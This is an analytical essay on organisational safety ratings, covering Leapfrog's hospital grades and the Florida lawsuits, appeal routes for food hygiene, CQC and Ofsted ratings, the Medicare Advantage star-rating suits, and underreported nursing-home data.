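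Leapfrog could have estimated the bias by looking at the many hospitals that began answering the survey after previously not responding. Their first scores would show roughly how well non-responding hospitals had been doing. The estimate would probably be too favourable, since hospitals may improve before they start reporting and the worst may never start, but it would give a rater some basis for choosing a figure between the average and the minimum. Campione admitted at the trial that the scores Leapfrog chose were "mathematically arbitrary".

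### What patients could see

An assumed score misleads people less if they know that the rater assumed it. Leapfrog's website gave readers reasons to think that an assumed score was a real result. Leapfrog stated there that the grade reflected how well a hospital did on safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey". On some measures it showed a question mark and the words "Declined to Report", so readers would naturally take a low score without a question mark as real.

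Leapfrog did explain, in a footnote on each of the four measures, that it had assigned a score because the hospital had declined to report. Jonah Berger, a marketing professor who testified for the hospitals, said it took 23 clicks to reach this explanation. The full method was on page 16 of a separate document, which about 3 per cent of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened between November 2024 and August 2025.

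Leapfrog objected that these web statistics were unreliable and did not prove that anyone had misunderstood a grade. The second objection is fair, since few people read the method behind any rating. But the figure shows that publishing a method is not enough to inform patients. The *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (2026) maintained that every element of the method was "made public and accessible to a lay audience", but Binder had testified at the trial that the document was not meant for the average lay person.

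The hospitals also presented evidence that patients acted on the grades. At West Boca Medical Center, walk-in visits to the emergency department fell by about 15 per cent from 2024 to 2025, while ambulance arrivals fell by only 3 per cent. Ambulance patients generally do not choose their hospital. A man with an open finger fracture left West Boca against medical advice after his daughter looked up its grade.

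The hospitals' own executives supplied these figures. A deserved F would also have driven patients away, and if the hospitals were dangerous, some of those patients were better off elsewhere. The evidence shows that a grade can change where people seek care, so a rater has good reason to be careful about what goes into it.

### Is it fair to press organisations to take part?

Leapfrog wanted the new scores to change hospitals' behaviour. Binder had written that assigning the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". Participation had been 64 per cent in 2023. It rose from 73 to 79 per cent after the change, according to the District Court's order. Romano's own hospital, UC Davis, received a D as a non-participant and then took part, partly because of pressure from other University of California hospitals.

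Pressure on hospitals to take part can reasonably be defended, because patients cannot find out for themselves whether a hospital's computers catch prescribing errors, and a voluntary survey is of limited use if the worst hospitals stay out. A hospital that has to report a weakness may also be more likely to fix it. Leapfrog argued at the trial that the penalty made patients safer by raising participation, but the judge found no evidence in the record that safety had improved as a result.

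Middlebrooks also doubted that safety was the only motive. Leapfrog sells licences to its data, and in 2022 contracts ranged from $7,500 to $252,607. An internal document recommended increasing participation so that Leapfrog could defend its prices. He concluded that Leapfrog had apparently put revenue ahead of accurate grades. The Leapfrog Group had said in 2025 that the licences had no influence on ratings, because it published the data and calculations behind every score. Publishing these would help outsiders detect favouritism towards one hospital, but a rule that penalises all non-participants can still benefit the rater financially even if it is public.

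A widely quoted email is more balanced in full than in the judge's order. Romano was replying to a colleague who had called the change "blackmail", and the order quotes him as calling the penalty "a simple business decision". WPTV's *Judge rules Leapfrog Group used unfair tactics in grading hospitals* includes his next words, "just like our decision not to participate". Romano thought both sides were acting out of self-interest. That seems a fair description of the dispute, but patients looking for a hospital had no part in the bargaining and still had to rely on the grade.

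Events since the ruling suggest that a rater can get high participation without the penalty. In July 2026, when hospitals that declined to answer risked only going ungraded, The Leapfrog Group (2026) announced that more than 2,400 hospitals had taken part in its survey, the most in its 26-year history. It partly credited regional business coalitions that encourage hospitals to report. It had also introduced a badge for hospitals that complete every section. This evidence is limited, because hospitals that joined to avoid the penalty may have stayed, and some may expect Leapfrog to win its appeal. Still, the record turnout weakens the claim that hospitals will report only if the alternative is a bad safety score.

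A rater can fairly press organisations to answer by naming those that refuse or by giving them a separate low grade for openness. Both would be accurate. Leapfrog instead counted a failure to answer against a hospital's safety grade, so a reader could not tell whether a hospital had failed on hand hygiene or had not answered the question.

### Are grades protected opinions?

In an appeal brief filed in September 2026, Leapfrog argued that the US Constitution protects its grades as opinions and that the hospitals had not proved malice (Mayer, 2026, *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades*). An Illinois court had accepted a free-speech defence in 2018 when it dismissed another hospital's lawsuit against Leapfrog.

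Binder warned that if the ruling stands, businesses could sue any rater, from Yelp to Moody's, over a rating that hurts them. She told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that the case would decide whether judges can examine any aspect of a rater's method. Bannow (2026), in *Leapfrog Group's legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality*, also described the case as a free-speech test for anyone who publishes ratings.

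The concern is serious, because a rater that had to defend each weight in court would soon stop publishing low grades. Even a rater that wins can face ruinous costs. Leapfrog called the five hospitals' request for $10.5 million in legal fees a "financial death sentence", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tenet system asks court to make Leapfrog pay $10.5M in legal fees* (2026).

The opinion defence fits some parts of a grade better than others. How much hand hygiene should count towards safety is a matter of opinion. But a score of 15 out of 100 for a named hospital looks like a statement of fact, and Leapfrog had no current facts to support it. A rater would have a stronger claim to the protection given to opinions if it clearly labelled its assumptions.

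### The injunction and its effects

The judge's order applies only to the five hospitals. Leapfrog may not grade them with its current method or a similar one if that method does any of the following:

- uses assumed values because a hospital supplied no data
- scores non-participants differently, through different values or different weights
- lowers a grade in any other way because a hospital did not supply data

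Leapfrog also had to withdraw the hospitals' grades for autumn 2024, spring 2025 and autumn 2025, and to tell everyone who had paid to license the grades that the court had found them deceptive and unfair. For the next round of grades, it had to include the same notice in its promotional material in five local postcode areas. The hospitals had asked for the notice to appear for six rounds, which the judge thought excessive.

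In her statement, Binder described the injunction as a ban on grading the five hospitals at all. The order is narrower, but the practical difference is small. Rule's method of leaving out the missing measures would probably break the condition on weights, because the remaining measures would carry more weight than they do for participating hospitals. Leapfrog could clearly comply by grading every hospital on federal data alone, but it would lose the information that only its survey collects.

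The last condition goes further than requiring honest labels. It appears to stop Leapfrog from marking down the five hospitals within the safety grade, even if Leapfrog explains the penalty prominently beside the letter. Middlebrooks wrote that even a score of zero would wrongly suggest poor performance. The free-speech objection is stronger against this condition than against the rest of the order, because a penalty clearly disclosed to every reader would not deceive them.

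Leapfrog decided to stop grading non-participants nationwide because its grades are a national programme. WUSF's *Florida hospitals surge to seventh nationally in Leapfrog's spring safety grades* (2026) reports that it listed roughly 450 hospitals as "Grade Not Assigned" in spring 2026. Maggie Gill, an executive responsible for the five hospitals, took this as an admission that Leapfrog could not grade such hospitals accurately. TechTarget's *Leapfrog* (2026) reports that Leapfrog said it was reviewing its method with its expert panel while it appealed.

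Leaving hospitals ungraded has raised the national share of A grades. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group releases Hospital Safety Grades, defying Tenet Healthcare legal threat* reported that 908 hospitals, or 32 per cent, received an A in spring 2025. In November 2026 about 900 hospitals received an A, but they made up 38 per cent of those graded, because Leapfrog left 447 others ungraded, by Castro's count. If those hospitals are included, the share is still 32 per cent.

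The number of hospitals graded D fell from roughly 200 in spring 2025, about 7 per cent of the more than 2,800 graded, to 35 in November 2026. Some hospitals will have improved, and some of the earlier Ds were probably due to the assigned scores. Others may be unsafe hospitals that no longer have a grade to warn patients, and patients cannot tell from "Grade Not Assigned" which hospitals those are.

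On 17 June 2026 Middlebrooks refused to reconsider his decision and, for now, denied the hospitals' request for legal costs, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*. The hospitals can ask again once Leapfrog has exhausted its appeals. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives Leapfrog until 18 December 2026 to file its final brief. WLRN's *43 Florida hospitals earn Leapfrog's straight-A recognition for patient safety* (2026) reported that on 20 November the appeal was still pending and eight Florida hospitals still had no grade.

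Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, then brought a separate case in a state court against both Leapfrog and Binder. According to Gay (2026), in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*, the state alleges that Leapfrog changed its scoring when it faced a revenue shortfall of about $540,000, and that staff members' messages show they knew the scores were arbitrary. The state also alleges that patients refused care because of the grades, and objects to the licences Leapfrog sells to hospitals that want to advertise their results.

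Florida is asking for an injunction, corrective notices to consumers, restitution and the surrender of profits, Vasquez reports in *Florida AG Says Hospital Rating Group Gave Failing Scores Without Data*. Unlike the five hospitals, which dropped their claim for damages before trial, the state wants Leapfrog to pay for the alleged harm as well as change its method.

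## How should a rated organisation be able to correct or appeal its rating?

The five Florida hospitals needed a federal lawsuit and eleven months to get Leapfrog's grades withdrawn. Most disputes about ratings are smaller. An inspector may have copied a figure incorrectly, or a nervous employee may have said that a policy did not exist when it did. The organisation needs a quick, inexpensive way to correct such errors, but the public still needs a warning if the rest of the report is sound.

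The next table lists six remedies, roughly from weakest to strongest. Most of the examples come from the British food hygiene scheme and England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC).

| Remedy | Who decides | Grounds | Time limits | Is the disputed rating public meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy check (CQC) | The inspection team, after an independent reviewer has checked its response | A fact in the draft is wrong or missing | 10 working days from the date of the draft | No |
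| Right of reply (food hygiene) | Nobody, since the rating stays the same | None needed | Any time before the next inspection | Yes, with the reply beside it |
| Internal review (CQC) | A deputy director, on an independent reviewer's advice | The CQC did not follow its own process | 15 working days to ask, and a target of 50 to finish | Yes, with a notice |
| Re-inspection (food hygiene) | An inspector, after a new visit | The business has fixed the faults | Any time after the repairs, with a visit usually within three months | Yes |
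| Independent appeal | A tribunal or other body outside the rater | The rating is wrong on the evidence | Each scheme sets its own | Depends on the scheme |
| Court review (England) | A judge | The rater acted unlawfully, for example unfairly or irrationally | Promptly, and within three months | Yes, unless a judge orders otherwise |

An accuracy check can change a rating, but a right of reply cannot. Independent appeals are rare. A care provider can appeal to a tribunal against some of the Care Quality Commission's enforcement decisions. But in the High Court case *Hexpress Healthcare Limited, R (on the application of) v Care Quality Commission* (2022), Mr Justice Mostyn noted that the legislation gives providers no appeal against a rating, even though a poor one can do serious economic and reputational damage. Providers can complain to an ombudsman or ask for judicial review, in which a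 judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Judicial review generally does not cover private raters, so a hospital graded by Leapfrog or an AI developer graded by a non-profit would have to find another law to sue under.

### Appealing a food hygiene rating

A café in England, Wales or Northern Ireland that disagrees with its rating should first ask the inspecting officer to explain it. Under the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme safeguards for businesses*, it has 21 days, including weekends, from learning of the rating to appeal in writing to the council. The council's lead food officer, a deputy, or their counterpart at another council reviews the case. The officer who gave the rating takes no part. The reviewer may order another visit and must answer within 21 days of receiving the appeal.

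Until then the public website shows the rating as "awaiting publication". If everyone keeps to the deadlines, an appeal can delay publication for six weeks at most. A café that loses its appeal can complain to an ombudsman about how the council handled the case, or seek judicial review of the decision, but the council publishes the rating anyway.

The right of reply has no deadline. A business can use it to describe improvements it has made or unusual circumstances on the day of the inspection, and the council publishes the comments beside the rating. The business sends its comments to the officer who did the inspection, and the council may remove remarks that are offensive, defamatory, irrelevant or "clearly inaccurate". Removing insults is reasonable, but the same power lets the council edit criticism of its own work.

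Re-inspection is for a business that accepts its rating and has made all the improvements the officer recommended. The business has to send evidence, such as receipts or photographs, and cannot choose the day of the visit. The officer checks hygiene in general, not only the improvements, so the rating can fall. According to the government's guide *Appeal, explain or improve your food hygiene rating*, most councils charge for re-inspection. Haringey Council's *Appeals and re-assessments of your hygiene rating* lists a fee of £300.

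In England, if the council does not charge for re-inspections, a food business can have only one between planned visits, and usually not in the first three months. If the council does charge, the business can request any number, and the visit takes place within three months. A business can therefore pay for several attempts at a better rating. For example, a borderline kitchen with a 40 per cent chance of a top rating on any one visit would have a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one in three visits. A rater that sells re-inspections could reduce the advantage of repeated attempts by publishing all recent results instead of only the latest.

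### Challenging the Care Quality Commission

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) emails a provider its draft report and allows 10 working days for comments. The CQC's *Assessing quality and performance* says the provider can correct slips such as a wrong job title, dispute a fact that influenced a judgement, or send evidence that the assessor missed. The evidence must relate to the time of the assessment.

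The guidance gives the example of a manager who tells an assessor that there is no safety policy. If the provider then shows that the policy existed on the day of the assessment, the CQC takes this into account in its judgement. If the provider wrote the policy afterwards, the report mentions it but the judgement normally stays the same. This keeps the accuracy check focused on correcting the original assessment rather than assessing later changes.

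A provider cannot use the check to dispute a rating merely because it disagrees. After publication it can ask for a "rating process review", but only on the ground that the CQC failed to follow its process for making rating decisions. The CQC's guidance allows one request of up to 500 words. A CQC employee who did not work on the assessment, or an outside expert, reviews any part of the process that went wrong, and a deputy director makes the final decision. The rating can go up or down as a result.

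Few challenges change a rating. The Care Quality Commission's *Dash Review* (2024) reported 140 accuracy challenges from 684 published assessments, about one for every five. After the provider had seen the draft, the overall rating changed in seven cases and the score for a category of evidence changed in 29. Even if challenges prompted all seven rating changes, only 5 per cent of challenges affected the overall rating.

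Challenges succeed even less often after publication. Providers had requested 970 rating reviews by the end of 2019, according to *Hexpress Healthcare v CQC*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon. Fewer than 3 per cent changed a rating, and the CQC closed 72 per cent for lack of proper grounds. Of the remaining 270 or so, at most one in nine succeeded.

These figures would look much the same whether the CQC's ratings were accurate or many of them were debatable. Boyd and colleagues found that inspectors can split almost evenly over identical evidence. A provider rated by one of the harsher inspectors has no grounds for a review if the inspector followed the process and got the facts right.

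The accuracy check also appears to miss errors. Factual inaccuracies in reports remained a persistent concern in a 2026 survey by the NHS Alliance, which represents health and care organisations. The NHS Alliance's *CQC inspections are still not fit for purpose* also reported that 65 per cent of leaders thought the quality of inspections had stayed the same or got worse in the past year. These are the views of leaders whose organisations the CQC rates, so they are weaker evidence than a count of errors. The CQC piloted a new assessment method from June to October 2026, partly to test whether providers can understand how it reached a rating (*Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method*, 2026).

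### What the English courts require

The CQC's accuracy check includes an independent reviewer because of a lawsuit. Legal Action Group's *R (SPP Health Ltd) v Care Quality Commission* explains that the CQC rated one of SSP Health's roughly 40 GP practices in north-west England inadequate, and declined to correct what the company said were factual errors in the draft report. The company then asked for a rating review, but the CQC refused because a mistake of fact was not a ground for one. The inspection team had therefore judged the accuracy of its own report, and nobody else would check it.

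In August 2016 Mrs Justice Andrews ruled that this was unfair and that the CQC must, if a provider asks, arrange an independent review of a refusal to correct a finding the provider says is "demonstrably wrong or misleading". She reasoned that a right to propose corrections is worth little without protection against an unfair refusal. The reviewer could work inside the CQC. Such a review would be faster and cheaper than going to court and would not usually delay publication.

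Her ruling covers facts that documents or other hard evidence can settle, but not an inspector's opinion of those facts. She did not find the rating review itself unfair. The CQC's announcement, *Judge finds rating review process fair* (2016), led with the fairness of the review and added that the judge had identified improvements to the CQC's accuracy procedure. The law firm Bevan Brittan, in *Court challenge to CQC factual accuracy process*, called the CQC's account surprising because SSP had won on what the judge called "the real issue".

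The CQC now has a reviewer check every response from its inspectors before the provider sees it. In 2017 another judge held that the provider should see the response before the reviewer does, so that it could answer the inspectors' reasons. Mostyn disagreed in 2022, in a case brought by Hexpress, an online prescribing service. He thought a further reply would waste time, because an allegation of factual error is either right or wrong. 39 Essex Chambers' *Consideration of the CQC's factual accuracy process and post-inspection improvements* reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed Hexpress's appeal in 2023.

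Hexpress also complained that the CQC had drawn conclusions from six patient records out of 60,000, and Mostyn allowed the company to argue at a full hearing that this was too few. The complaint shows why courts are awkward places to argue about evidence. The number of records and what was in them matter much more than the share of the total. Five of the six raised concerns. If they were a fair random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval puts the share of all records with similar problems at 36 per cent or more. That is enough to show that problems were common, though not how bad the service was.

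The Court of Appeal considered a school's right to complain in a dispute between Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, and Durand Academy in London. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2018), Ofsted inspected the school in late 2016, found it inadequate and recommended special measures, the most serious category. Once a report was final, Ofsted's procedure let other schools challenge the judgement itself, but not schools in this position, which had the most to lose.

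A High Court judge found this "not a rational or fair process" and quashed Ofsted's report on Durand Academy, as George reported in *Durand Academy's special measures Ofsted report quashed by the High Court*. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in December 2018. It found the procedure as a whole fair because schools like Durand had extra safeguards before the report became final, according to Schools Week's *Ofsted wins appeal against Durand Academy High Court ruling*.

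Under both lines of cases, a rater in England need only offer one real chance to object, provided it comes before publication. This is a legal minimum, and the courts were not asked what would produce the most accurate ratings.

### The insurer and the silent phone call

American insurers have gone to court over ratings far more often, because much money depends on them. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that older Americans can choose instead of the government's own cover. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives each plan one to five stars, and a plan usually needs four to earn a bonus payment.

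One measure tests whether a plan's call centre can help people who speak little English. In 2024 a French-speaking test caller rang a centre that served several UnitedHealthcare plans and got through to a French-speaking employee. A voice started to speak but cut out. Fifteen seconds later the caller said "Hello?" in English. Nobody spoke after that, and the centre disconnected the call after about eight minutes.

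CMS marked the call as unsuccessful. It was the centre's only failure, but a single failure rules out five stars on that measure, and losing that star lowered the overall rating of several plans by half a star. UnitedHealthcare put the cost at $190 million in bonus payments, according to Becker's *CMS ups UnitedHealth, Centene star ratings after court challenges*.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas ruled for the insurer in *UnitedHealthcare Benefits of Texas, Inc. v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2024). Under CMS's published guidelines, once a call connects, the caller asks an introductory question, and the call fails if the employee cannot help. The caller in this case never asked the question. CMS argued that it would be absurd to make a caller ask questions on a silent line. Judge Jeremy Kernodle replied that CMS had written the guidelines and was responsible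 for any absurd results.

He also criticised how CMS had handled the complaint. UnitedHealthcare first objected in July and suggested a technical fault. On 19 September, after obtaining a recording and seeing CMS's answers, it pointed out that the caller had skipped the question. Five days later CMS sent essentially the same reply as before, with one sentence added. The case is a good argument against Mostyn's view that a further reply adds little, because UnitedHealthcare made its winning point in one.

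The contractors who made the test calls also advised CMS on whether to uphold complaints about those calls, and CMS repeated their advice almost word for word. Kernodle held that this delegation was unlawful. That part of his ruling now looks weak, because the US Supreme Court overturned the main precedent for it in June 2025. The arrangement is still poor practice, for the same reason that SSP's inspectors should not have made the final decision on their own report.

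Kernodle ordered CMS to recalculate the ratings without the call. CMS published the new ratings on 2 December 2024, 48 days into the 54-day enrolment period in which patients chose their plans. The court had ruled quickly, within eight weeks of the insurer suing, but the correction still came too late for most of the people who used the rating. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS withdraws notice of appeal over UnitedHealthcare's MA star ratings lawsuit* reported that CMS gave notice of an appeal in January 2025 and withdrew it the same week.

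The judgment does not show that the centre served French speakers well, because a silent call is poor evidence of good or bad service. The underlying fault was that the measure allowed no failures. If CMS made 50 test calls to a centre that handles 99 per cent of calls properly, the centre would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one. A more forgiving cut point would correct the measure for every insurer, whereas removing one disputed call corrects only one insurer's rating.

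### How the other star-rating suits ended

SCAN Health Plan had already won its dispute with CMS in June 2024. CMS had changed how it set cut points, and a judge held that CMS's own regulations required a different calculation. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge sides with SCAN Health Plan in dispute with CMS* reports that SCAN's rating had dropped from 4.5 to 3.5 stars, which its chief executive said cost $250 million. Elevance Health also won an adjustment.

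Insurers did worse in later suits over the 2025 ratings. Humana sued in October 2024, and a judge dismissed the case in July 2025 because the company had sued before CMS decided its internal appeal. CMS rejected that appeal six months after Humana sued, according to Home Health Care News' *Judge Dismisses Humana's Medicare Advantage Star Ratings Lawsuit Against CMS* (2025). The internal appeal was optional, so Humana had lost time by using it.

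The same judge then rejected Humana's challenge to three test calls in October 2025, finding that CMS had not acted arbitrarily, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Humana to appeal loss in MA star ratings lawsuit*. An appeals court heard the case on 4 December 2026. *5th Circ. Weighs If Humana Medicare Star Ratings Invalid* (Brewer, 2026) reported that the judges pressed Humana to explain why the ratings were invalid.

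Two other insurers lost on appeal in Washington. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Louisiana had merged two contracts, and CMS included data from the discontinued contract after the insurer argued for including it. The insurer then challenged the resulting 3.5-star rating and lost in June 2026, Becker's *BCBS Louisiana loses 2025 Medicare Advantage star ratings appeal* reported. In July the same court rejected Alignment Healthcare's claims that CMS had treated it differently from other insurers and left key decisions to a contractor, according to Becker's *Alignment loses 2025 star ratings appeal against CMS*.

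Clover Health instead challenged the measures themselves. In May 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered CMS to recalculate Clover's rating without 20 of them. The National Law Review's *Clover Health Decision Raises Significant Questions for CMS Star Ratings Framework* explains that ten used data the law did not allow CMS to use for this purpose, and that CMS had adopted the other ten without the public consultation the law required. Clover's largest plan rose from 3.5 to 4.5 stars.

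The removed measures included flu vaccination, preventing falls and getting needed care. The judge did not find that CMS had measured any of them wrongly. Clover's rating therefore rose by a full star, although its members had the same plan with the same record on falls. It matters whether an agency has followed the law, but patients can't judge a plan's quality from a court victory of this kind.

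CMS then recalculated other insurers' bonus payments without some of the disputed measures and kept a new result only if it was higher, according to Becker's *CMS rewrites MA star ratings calculations mid-game*. SCAN and Alignment sued in July because CMS would not apply the full Clover method to everyone, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *'The system is undeniably broken'*. CMS appealed against the Clover ruling the same month (Halleman, 2026, *CMS appeals Clover MA stars lawsuit*).

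More insurers have followed Clover in suing in Georgia. CVS Health sued there in October over ratings that it said would cost it more than $2 billion (Clough, 2026, *CVS Says Faulty Medicare Advantage Ratings Will Cost It $2B*). In November, UnitedHealth asked a court there to cancel dozens of its 2027 ratings (Ferrarin, 2026, *UnitedHealth Joins Wave Of Medicare Advantage Rating Suits*).

### Do appeals do more harm than good?

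Critics of appeals argue that they delay warnings, and Hexpress is a worrying example. Two of its patients had died after overdoses of a drug it prescribed. The CQC inspected the service on 17 May 2022 and found its safety inadequate, but did not plan to publish its report until 25 October. A court order then delayed the report by another month. Throughout this delay, the service's most recent rating was "good", from 2019.

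The CQC caused more of this delay than the court did. Hexpress sent its corrections on 14 July, within the deadline, and the CQC returned its final response 14 weeks later. The two were also disputing a warning notice, which the CQC withdrew. Corrections need not take that long if the rater has a deadline too, as councils do for food hygiene appeals. Durand is a better example of a lawsuit causing delay. Two years passed between the inspection and the Court of Appeal's ruling, and by then the school had a new operator and a new name.

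A rater can also publish a disputed rating and mark it as under review, as the CQC does for process reviews. For a safety rating, this seems better than hiding it, as Maryland does when a doctor appeals, because customers who see the notice can decide how cautious to be. The case for withholding a rating is stronger before anyone has checked its facts. A false accusation is hard to take back, and a delay of a few weeks does limited damage if the regulator can close a dangerous kitchen in the meantime.

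The second objection is that appeals favour organisations with lawyers. This is clearly true of court review. Cygnet, a hospital company, persuaded the High Court in 2025 that apparent bias had affected seven of the CQC's inspection reports. The judge quashed only one decision, because the others would very probably have been much the same without the bias. The schedule of costs came to more than £550,000, according to Mental Health Law Online's *R (Cygnet Health Care Ltd) v CQC* (2025). The CQC had to pay most of Cygnet's reasonable costs, but few care homes could have risked losing.

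A free review on a 500-word form is much fairer, although an organisation's resources may still affect the outcome. Hospitals made the fewest requests for CQC rating reviews up to 2019 but had the highest success rate, 16 per cent. They may have had better advice or better cases. Abolishing internal reviews would make the inequality worse, since only organisations that can afford to go to court would have any remedy.

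It is harder to establish whether appeals make inspectors timid, but one exchange in the UnitedHealthcare case suggests that they can. The insurer had also disputed another test call, and the contractors recommended excluding it. A CMS official was puzzled, because the recording appeared to match the caller's report. The contractors answered that they "wanted to err on the side of caution", and CMS excluded the call. CMS therefore gave up a bad mark that its own official thought was supported, though one exchange is not enough to tell how common this is.

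CMS made this problem worse when it recalculated ratings after Clover, because insurers could only gain. Suppose a rater misplaces 100 organisations, half too high and half too low. If appeals correct all the low ones, the number of errors halves, but every remaining error makes an organisation look safer than it is. The CQC and the food hygiene scheme reduce the imbalance by letting ratings fall on review. That may discourage some organisations with a good case, but it also gives those rated too high a reason not to appeal. A rater could go further and let patients, parents or staff ask for a review of a rating they think is too high.

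Leaving an error in place also does harm, because the organisation loses customers to competitors that may be less safe. An independent reader who checks disputed facts before publication prevents some of this for very little money. A review of the judgement itself costs more, but the food hygiene scheme offers one to every café, and there seems to be no good reason to offer a hospital less.

### Ofsted after Ruth Perry

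Some ratings do great harm even though they contain no error that an appeal could correct. In November 2022 Ofsted inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading. Inspectors judged it good in every category except leadership, which they called inadequate because of failings in safeguarding, the arrangements for protecting children. That lowered the school's overall rating from "outstanding" to "inadequate". The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report. In December 2023 a coroner ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death.

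Inspectors returned in June 2023 and judged the school good. Its problems had been fixable within months, but a parent who saw only the word "inadequate" could not have told it apart from a school that was failing at everything. The wait before publication gives a school time to correct the draft, but during that wait Perry knew the grade and Ofsted's confidentiality rules limited whom she could tell.

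In September 2024 the government ended single-word overall judgements for state schools in England. Ofsted also began to pause inspections when safeguarding was the only serious problem. The school has up to three months to fix the problem, and Ofsted re-inspects it before making the final judgement. This is safe only if someone makes sure children are protected in the meantime.

Since November 2025 Ofsted has issued report cards. Inspectors grade several areas separately, such as achievement, inclusion and leadership, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". They record safeguarding only as met or not met.

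Report cards may well contain more mistakes than the old judgements, because each card has more grades and more boundaries between them, and inspectors have more room to disagree about which area a failing belongs to, as they did at the CQC. But a mistake about attendance no longer decides the only word that parents read, and a reviewer can correct it without reopening the whole inspection.

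## Which standards hold when the rated organisations are competitors?

Companies that sell to the same customers can profit from a competitor's poor safety grade, whereas state schools compete for pupils but nobody at a school profits from a neighbour's poor report card. Suppose two ferry companies, Alder and Birch, each carry 500,000 passengers a year, and one passenger in ten will switch to a company with a better safety grade. If both have an A and Birch drops to a B, Alder gains 50,000 passengers without changing anything on its own ships, but neither company gains passengers if both drop to a B.

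Alder can therefore gain by becoming safer, but also by making its own record look better or Birch's look worse, which may be much cheaper. Its grade also serves as advertising. Records that a public body might readily hand over are trade secrets for Alder, because they reveal its costs and plans. A lawsuit can also be worth the expense, as it was for the Medicare insurers whose bonuses depended on half a star in their ratings.

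### Self-reported staffing in nursing homes

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars, based partly on how many staff they have. VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) explains that until 2018 each home supplied its own staffing figures, which covered only a short period around its yearly inspection. CMS, the federal Medicare agency, then switched to daily hours from payroll records.

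Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt compared reported staffing with payroll records for 15,399 nursing homes between April 2017 and March 2018. According to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, 70 per cent of the homes reported more staff than their payrolls showed. The gap was widest at for-profit homes and narrowest at government-run ones.

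Some of this reporting was truthful. The researchers also found that staffing rose sharply in the two weeks around an inspection, so a home could accurately report a fortnight that was unlike the rest of its year. That figure would mislead a family choosing a home about as much as a false one. Payroll data also have faults. Industry groups objected that the payroll system deducts a 30-minute meal break and may leave out hours beyond 40 a week worked by salaried staff. The researchers accepted that it might not capture salaried staff accurately, but pointed out that four in five nursing home employees are paid by the hour.

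The payroll records also showed how staffing varied by day, which the old form could not. In *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, Williams, Zheng and White (2019) tracked about 15,650 homes and found that staffing was about 17 per cent lower at weekends than on weekdays, and 38 per cent lower for registered nurses, the most highly trained group.

Staffing hours are harder to inflate in a payroll than on a form because they have to match the wages the home paid. But payroll records are not independent evidence, and HHS OIG, the US health department's internal watchdog, still describes the system as holding "self-reported provider data". *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* found that official measures of staff turnover, which draw on the same records, miss a growing number of short-term workers.

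The homes' figures on harm to residents are less accurate. CMS publishes each home's rate of falls with major injury, using the home's own assessments. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* covered falls that put residents in hospital. For-profit homes, chains and larger homes left out the most.

The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that the watchdog examined. The watchdog concluded that a low published rate probably reflects missing reports more than safe care. Suppose one home has 10 serious falls and reports them all, while another of the same size has 14 and reports half. The second home publishes 7 and looks safer, so a reader choosing between them would do better to ignore the published rates.

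HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found a similar record for the same kind of injury among agencies that send nurses to patients' homes. CMS agreed with both of OIG's recommendations on nursing homes, which were to make the data on falls complete and to see whether the same methods could improve other measures. It had not yet carried out either, and its next update is due in January 2027.

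A manager who reports every fall loses residents to a competing home that doesn't, even if both managers would prefer that everyone report honestly. David Grabowski, one of the Harvard researchers, told McKnight's that CMS rarely audited measures such as pressure ulcers and pain, and he urged it to audit more.

The smaller the penalty, the more often a rater must audit. If hiding falls earns a nursing home $100,000 a year and the rater audits 5 per cent of homes, the penalty must exceed $2 million before hiding them loses money on average. If the rater audits 25 per cent, the penalty only has to exceed $400,000. A private rater cannot fine anyone, so it needs frequent audits, a public penalty such as withdrawing the grade, or records from someone else. For falls, such records already exist in the bills that hospitals send Medicare for treating residents.

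### Do ratings make organisations safer?

Customers and managers may respond to a rating without anyone becoming safer. The most influential evidence that ratings can improve safety comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera film of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the scheme began in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting the restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

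Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched inspection results to the sales tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its inspection score. Afterwards, an A brought a restaurant about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent.

The higher scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or from inspectors becoming more lenient once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors don't control. They found that admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 per cent, and concluded that the kitchens had become cleaner.

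They estimated the fall by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illness with other digestive illness:

effect = (change in food-related illness in LA − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in LA − change elsewhere)

For example, if food-related admissions fell by 30 per cent in Los Angeles and 10 per cent elsewhere, while other digestive illness stayed the same everywhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of 20 percentage points. The method works only if food-related illness would have changed by the same percentage in both places without the cards.

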